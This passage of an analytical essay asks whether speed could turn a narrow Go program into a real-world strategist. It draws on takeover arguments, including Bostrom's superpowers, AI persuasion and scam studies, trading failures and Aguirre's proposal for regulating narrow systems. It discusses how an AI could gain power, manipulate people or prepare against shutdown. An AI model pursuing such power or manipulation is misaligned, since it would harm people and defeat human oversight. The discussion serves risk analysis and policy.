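To give a Go program strategic capacity, developers would have to widen its environment to include people and institutions, and replace its 17 grids of stones with inputs that can represent an email or a contract. The program would need training data or experience to learn how people respond to offers and threats. It would also need a wider range of actions, such as sending messages, running software or spending money, and a way to score the results. A thousandfold increase in speed would provide none of these, though it could make the new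 training much quicker once developers had set it up.

After these changes, the result would probably no longer be the system in the original question. Changing AlphaZero's inputs alone would require a different network, and most of what the old one had learned about Go stones would be useless for reading contracts. The search procedure might carry over, as it largely did in AlphaProof, but AlphaProof began as a language model and was trained on mathematical problems rather than games of Go.

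A company could modify a very fast Go program until it became dangerous, and the old program's harmless record would be little evidence about the new one. But the company could make the same system without ever building a Go program. Starting from a language model would be easier, since it already has much of the necessary knowledge about the world.

Language models can do some of the work of extending a narrow system to new tasks, which could make this much faster. In the GameSmith project, they designed the new games, wrote most of the rules as code and checked one another's work, although people had written the three templates that controlled the scoring. The models could do this because they could already read a specification and write a program, which a Go program cannot do at any speed.

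## Skill at Go compared with strategy in the world

Even if skill at Go does not transfer to other tasks, it might already be the kind of skill that strategy in the world requires. People often compare war and business to chess or Go because the games reward planning ahead against an opponent who is doing the same. A program that plans better than any human at Go might therefore seem able to do the same in war or business if it were applied to them.

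### Six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to take over the world. The table compares them with what a Go program can do.

| Superpower | What it would allow | What a Go program has |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Practice that improves its Go, by a procedure engineers wrote |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition | Plans for stones, against one opponent |
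| Social manipulation | Winning people's support | Nothing |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure | Nothing |
| Technology research | Inventing weapons and other powerful tools | Nothing |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence and resources | Nothing of its own, though its owners can sell its analysis |

A system would not need all six powers at the start. Bostrom argues that a system with intelligence amplification could use it to gain the other five, and that one with strategizing might arrange for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. A Go program would therefore need only one of these two. Strategizing is the obvious candidate, but in Bostrom's sense it includes forecasting events and setting priorities in the world, and a program could not seek researchers' help without knowing that researchers exist.

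*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom can derive the six superpowers only by using "intelligence" in a very broad sense. According to the post, a machine that can do nearly everything a human mind can do would very likely acquire them all, but one that is merely good at prediction and at finding means to ends very likely would not, because research, persuasion and the use of language take much more than that. One reader replied that a few features of the mind might account for most human reasoning, so improving them would bring many skills at once. That may be true of human minds, but a Go program is not intelligent even in the narrower sense.

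Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has argued that an AI could be dangerous without being general. In a 2018 book chapter, he describes "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberattack or the manipulation of people, any of which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks they could appear at any point between narrow systems and superintelligence. His argument is a good reason not to assume that every narrow system is harmless, and speed could matter for some of them. A program that searches for flaws in software, for example, would find more on a faster computer. Go is not a crucial capability, because even the best player in the world gains no power over people outside the game.

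### Predicting the winner without the moves

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against the chess engine Stockfish. A player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but can confidently predict that they will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without being able to describe how it would win. This argument answers critics who want an exact plan before they take the danger seriously.

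*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers a match between AlphaZero and all the world's grandmasters, working together and playing one move a day. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, but also draws a more cautious lesson from chess, that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

The analogy shows that someone can be sure of a result without knowing the moves. But people are sure Stockfish will win because it has won an enormous number of games under the same rules. No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so confidence about who would win has to come from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms people at everything, including strategy. Stockfish's record is no evidence that such a system will exist, or that a faster Stockfish would become one.

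A system could have gaps in its ability and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions but still has theoretical odds of about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The post suggests that an AI with similar gaps could still defeat humanity in a fight for control of the future. That is plausible if the gaps are as rare as Stockfish's are in chess, but a Go program would lack almost all the abilities needed for such a fight.

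### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

| Feature | Go | World affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and fully known | Laws change, people break them, and much about nature and people is unknown |
| Information | Both players see the whole position | Rivals hide their plans, and nobody records most facts |
| Opponents | One, who is trying to win | Many, who may form alliances, change sides or take no interest |
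| Simulation | Exact and very cheap | Rough, expensive and often impossible |
| Score | A clear win or loss | Disputed, and sometimes unclear for decades |
| Starting resources | Almost equal | Very unequal |

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing", partly because the players of chess and Go can see everything (Quanta Magazine, reprinted in Mind Matters, 2021). But machines also win at Stratego, which hides information from its players, so hidden information alone does not stop machines from beating people.

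A game program can turn speed into skill because it can practice in simulation. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. A planner who wanted to learn from the same number of five-year political campaigns, one after another, would need 105 million years. The planner could use a computer model of politics instead, but the lessons would be only as good as the model, and a faster computer would also learn the model's mistakes sooner.

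A clear score matters for people too. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala cites psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions, in which chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants become reliably good at their work, while intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers do not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out.

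Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who group warfare with poker as activities in which the outcome is uncertain but the best moves reliably improve the odds. A general system could learn to make such moves, but it would have to wait for events in the world to play out to get much of the feedback.

Some differences between Go and the world would even help a superintelligence. A stronger Go player can only choose better moves, but a superintelligence acting in the world might also change the rules, attack an unguarded weakness or recruit the other side's supporters. A true superintelligence would therefore have more ways to surprise people than the chess program Stockfish does.

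### Playing "3-dimensional chess"

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields, but they doubt that this advantage will extend to long-term strategy. People can judge a bridge design, a piece of software or a game of chess soon after it is finished, but they can judge a ten-year plan for a company or country only after somebody has carried it out. The world is also too chaotic to reward elaborate plans of move and countermove.

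Strategy in the world has been compared to weather forecasting, where complex models easily beat simple rules of thumb over a few days but lose most of their advantage over longer periods. If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. A faster computer would not provide those measurements.

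Training a system to make long-term plans is also hard. A Go program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but no system can return the world to an earlier state. If each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. AlphaZero played 38,000 training games in under four minutes, but nobody could try a political strategy that many times.

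Of the skills on Bostrom's list, Barak and Edelman regard hacking, technology research and economic productivity as work for engineers and scientists, who are not usually the people in charge. They doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, since an adult's greater intelligence is of limited use in getting a toy away from a child. They also cite Swedish army tests of mental ability, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the company heads earned three times as much. These figures suggest that raw mental ability is not what makes a successful leader, but they describe differences between people and may be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

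Barak and Edelman think a hostile AI would have to defeat people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and they expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage. Chess offers mixed support for this. Teams of a human and a program used to beat programs alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything.

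A reader objected that an AI needs only one strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every strategy. Another pointed out that science also depends on long-term plans. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. He cites "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. This seems the most useful reply, because researchers can test how far AI can surpass the best human forecasters.

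### Forecasting the news

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that speed alone will give AI only a limited advantage outside games. They think machines beat people so easily at chess because people are slow, but argue that few real tasks need superhuman speed. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say an automatic tool can handle the fast part while people stay in charge. In many other areas, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

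Researchers have since tested AI forecasters extensively, often using the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round of the institute's ForecastBench test, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

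In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. The superforecasters in the test had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The company also suspects AI systems of copying prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5 had seen these prices for some questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives its suspicion some support. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market prices they were given, so this failure is not specific to AI.

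Live competitions avoid relying on outdated human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

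At the end of 2026, AI forecasters have roughly caught up with trained people but have not clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, expects the prediction to fail and offers chess as a parallel, because chess programs kept improving after they matched people. AI forecasters will have to stop improving if chance sets a limit close to the accuracy of the best human forecasters, and the results so far fit either account.

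De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives better evidence against the claim that speed rarely matters. He calls speed and capacity AI's main advantage in forecasting, where humans often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long. By his estimate, a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, which makes it about 80 times as fast if he works a 40-hour week. For one question, an AI system from a forecasting company he works with read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed was valuable there because the system could already find and understand the documents.

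### Changing people's minds

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for good results, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

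When the researchers then held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. A debater's average reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. Because the researchers restricted speed and length together, their effects cannot be separated, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information the AI could provide. Still, this is good evidence that a general system's faster output can give it more influence over people.

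The participants lost nothing by holding these opinions, so the result doesn't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interests. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but people often give to charity willingly. A simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a fraudster builds up a relationship before asking for money, was a closer test. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked, according to Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. The prediction now looks doubtful, though a simulated scam is weaker evidence than a real one.

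AI's success at persuading people in experiments may not carry over to everyday life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that it has, even though any political campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals outside the laboratory, but warns that persuasion is much harder to measure than mathematical or hacking ability. One likely obstacle is holding people's attention because, unlike participants in an experiment, most people have not agreed to have a conversation and can close the window.

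### Starting with fewer pieces

A new AI system would start with a tiny share of the world's resources, so its position would be closer to chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of the usual pieces, than to an ordinary game with equal sides. A pawn is conventionally worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

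In 2016 the chess program Komodo played a four-game match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. It gave him a different advantage in each game, and won one and drew three. In November 2020 it beat him after starting two pawns down, a loss of about 5 per cent of its army. Leela Chess Zero's developers have since trained versions of their program to play without a knight or even the queen, and these beat many strong players in fast games. They win partly by setting problems for opponents who make mistakes, which took special training as well as calculation.

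Skill can make up for some missing material, but only up to a point. In chess, no program can win with a lone king, because a king cannot give checkmate by itself. Shin Jinseo's win over KataGo with a two-stone head start suggests a similar limit in Go. Extra speed lets a program overcome a somewhat larger handicap, but if the position is lost against correct play, even a perfect program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes.

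Odds chess could understate what a superintelligence might do with few resources. Chess pieces never change sides, but in the world a clever player can earn, borrow or steal the other side's resources, and can cooperate for years before anyone realises there is a conflict. Odds chess could also overstate what a superintelligence might do, because its opponents in the world could switch off its computers or pass laws against it, which chess players can't do. Nobody knows how much skill would make up for a given shortage of resources in the world, and chess results don't provide an estimate.

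### Acting through machines, money or people

In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo could affect the board only because Aja Huang of DeepMind was willing to place its stones. A robot arm could have replaced Huang, but AlphaGo would still only have been placing stones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people worried about AI should think less about intelligence and more about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI systems to keep becoming more capable but think people can limit how much power those systems acquire.

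To act through machines, a system needs a connection to them and either permission to use them or the ability to break in. It must be able to predict what its commands will do and find out whether they worked. It also needs people or other machines to do the fuelling and repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access its task requires and adding circuit breakers that stop it when a reading passes a safe limit. A faster system can send commands sooner, but it can't make lorries and cranes move faster.

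A system could pay to use machines it does not control. It would need a way to earn money, an account or a person to hold it, and sellers willing to deal. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is one founder's account, but if it is true, a system could start with almost no money. Gains like that would be hard to repeat with larger sums. Trading algorithms already move far more money, but they do so for their owners and under rules their owners set.

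People can do things that few machines can, such as signing a lease or talking their way into a building. To act through people, a system needs to be able to reach them, use language well, and have some idea of what they want and what would make them suspicious. The charity experiment shows that current language models can already get strangers to give money through text alone. A fast system could hold thousands of these conversations at once, though each person would still read and act at human speed.

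A Go program would achieve little in any of these ways. If its owners connected it to a bank account, they would have to decide which payment each of its 362 possible moves stood for. The program would still choose moves for their effect on the game, regardless of what happened to the money.

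## Narrow, fast systems with wide effects

A Go program connected to a bank account could lose a lot of money very quickly, even without any plan for it. Müller and Cannon concede that narrow systems could do great damage in this way, and programs far simpler than AlphaZero have already done so in financial markets.

### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

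High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so these resales made it sell faster even though no new long-term buyers had appeared. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, its target for the next minute rose from 1,800 to 9,000. Other traders bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

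By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but people who had sold at a smaller discount still lost money.

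The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The two sales also differed in method, because the earlier one involved human traders and programs that took account of the price.

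*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before it. It finds that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. The high-frequency traders could trade extremely fast but were not willing to hold much for long, and the investors who might have held more had only minutes to react.

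### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, because a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function also no longer checked whether an order was complete, because Knight had moved that check in 2005 without retesting the function.

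When trading opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders set off the old function. The server kept buying and selling for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it made four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The firm lost more than $460 million.

That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of about $115 each. A clerk making the same mistake every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in that time and, at the same average loss, cost the firm about $31,000. The comparison is rough, because so many trades also moved prices against Knight, but it shows how much of the loss came from speed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) states that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

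Speed also hampered the people trying to stop it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. Staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and one attempt removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began malfunctioning in the same way.

But Knight also had time to prevent the failure. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. In 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the SEC's market access rule. It was the first case the SEC had brought under that rule.

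The fund company's program and Knight's router were able to have wide effects, despite being unsophisticated, because the exchanges accepted their orders immediately and their owners had billions of dollars, or the credit, to back those orders.

### Causing damage and steering events

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, observes that superfast trading algorithms have transformed the stock market and made fortunes, but doubts that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be very successful. A trade takes effect as soon as an exchange matches it with another order, but a diplomat who thinks faster cannot do much to hurry the people who must read a treaty, argue about it at home and agree to it before it takes effect. Speed can help in dealing with people, since AI persuaders lost their lead over human debaters when researchers held them to human length and pace, but even without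 those limits the persuaders had to wait for each reply.

Throwing a market into chaos for 20 minutes is much easier than moving it to a chosen price and keeping it there while others trade against you. Steering a market requires a picture of the desired outcome, a way to notice when events depart from it, and new plans when other people resist, while chaos requires only a large effect in some direction. A system trying to ruin the market would have had reason to prepare for being paused or shut down. But the selling program did nothing to get around the five-second pause that ended the flash crash, and Knight's router did nothing to prevent the firm's staff from finally stopping it.

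Some fast trading programs do steer, within narrow limits. Kirilenko's team found that when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, prices tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for at least 20 seconds. This fits a theory in which the fastest traders profit by acting on new information before slower ones can change their prices. Like a Go program, these trading programs can beat opponents who are trying to beat them, but only in the contest their designers prepared them for.

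A missile launch or an explosion at a chemical plant can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades. Where the damage is permanent, a fast system with a simple fault and no plan could do more harm than a slow one with a clever plan. The five-second pause suggests a remedy, since safeguards can also be automatic and fast, provided someone has foreseen what they need to detect.

### A drone that beats racing champions

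Drone racing requires more skill than either of those trading programs had. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, an autonomous drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. One neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and another, trained mostly in simulation, uses the drone's estimated position and speed to control its thrust and rotation. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

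Speed is a large part of this skill. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, while expert pilots took about 220. At 20 metres a second, a drone travels 4.4 metres during the human delay and 0.8 metres during Swift's. A faster computer could shorten the delay further, but the motors would still limit how sharply the drone could turn. Swift also had no training in recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if their drone still works.

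Here the power comes mainly from the system's own skill, but that skill is only flying through gates quickly. People could use similar skills to search a collapsed building or guide a weapon, but they would need other sensors and equipment. The harm a weapon did would depend on where its owners sent it.

### Tools for designing biology

Most of the power of biological design tools comes from the people using them. These programs predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones with a desired property. A researcher chooses the problem, decides which suggestions to trust, and makes and tests the molecules in a laboratory. The program produces only information, which may contribute to a medicine, to nothing or, if misused, to something dangerous.

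A faster tool generates more candidates in a day, but the laboratory work takes as long as before. Even so, a narrow tool could contribute to biological warfare, one of Sotala's crucial capabilities, without representing people, politics or war, because its users would supply the purpose and the wider knowledge.

### Rules that treat narrow systems differently

These cases matter for proposals to restrict general AI while allowing narrow systems to become superhuman. If extra speed could turn a Go program into a real-world strategist, faster hardware alone would defeat an exemption for narrow systems. Otherwise, regulators can concentrate on changes to what a system can observe, learn and do.

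In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) makes one of the more detailed proposals, which would set requirements for a system by how many of three properties it has. The properties are autonomy (the ability to act without much human oversight), generality (the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not trained for), and intelligence (the ability to match human experts at what the system does best). Aguirre considers the combination of all three the most dangerous.

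| Strong in | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| All three, and above a computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

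A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The caps are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ a second for running it, and only an international agreement could lift them. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could avoid that liability by showing that its system was narrow, meaning that people had designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.

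AlphaGo passes easily, and the essay uses it as an example of a capable but controllable tool. MuZero is less clear, because Aguirre lists it as strongly general, but each trained copy plays only one game and so seems to fit his definition of narrow. A law would have to specify whether it covers the method or each trained copy.

Knight's router would probably count as strong only in autonomy, which the essay illustrates with financial trading bots. That would put it in the second-lowest tier, and its eight servers would fall far below the computing caps. This may not be a flaw, because the proposal leaves narrow systems to the rules of their own industries, and Knight had broken one of those rules. But a cap on calculations per second would not stop a system from sending too many orders, so markets also need limits on orders and losses.

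Biological design tools fit less well, because they can be narrow and take no actions of their own. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than its three properties suggest. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, he explains that the danger can come from a tool's users. Someone who wanted chemical weapons could in principle hire a team of chemists, but would need money and people willing to break the law. Capable tools could remove that obstacle, so he would restrict public release of the most powerful ones.

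### Combining and widening narrow systems

The main objection to such proposals is that narrow systems don't have to stay narrow or separate. A language model that plays chess badly can pass the position to Stockfish and play the move Stockfish returns. Together they are general and superhuman at chess, although neither program has changed. Someone could connect the same model to a trading program, a tool that finds flaws in software and a molecule designer, each of which counted as narrow by itself.

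Aguirre concedes part of this. He notes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His test for autonomy therefore includes systems that people could easily adapt to act alone. His definition of "narrow" has no similar condition, though it could have one.

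Aguirre also sees combined systems as an opportunity. Several limited systems, combined in ways people can understand, could do much of what a single general system would do, while people made the important decisions. If a system did act alone, its developers would have to estimate its probability of failure and justify the estimate, ideally with a mathematical proof. So far, such proofs exist only for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls extending them to AI very ambitious.

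His computing caps would also apply to combined systems, because the total for any output includes the training of every network that contributed to it. Three networks that each took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train would each be under the cap, but a system that used all three would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10²⁷.

This answer works well for large systems that companies assemble openly, but less well for small ones. Ten networks of 10²⁵ operations each would use only a tenth of the allowance, and some combinations of ten might still be dangerous. Better algorithms make the problem harder. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, then after five years about 10²⁵ operations would achieve what 10²⁷ does now. He accepts that regulators may eventually have to lower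 the caps or judge systems directly by their risks and abilities.

Users could also combine tools after their developers had released them. The proposed liability would help somewhat, since everyone responsible for a highly general, capable and autonomous system would share it. But a court would have to decide whether the maker of a chess engine or a protein model was responsible for what a stranger built with it. An exemption for narrow systems would be safer if it lapsed whenever someone gave a system new inputs, tools or permissions. A faster processor alone need not end a Go program's exemption, but it should prompt a new check of a trading system like Knight's, whose errors reach the market before anyone can stop them.
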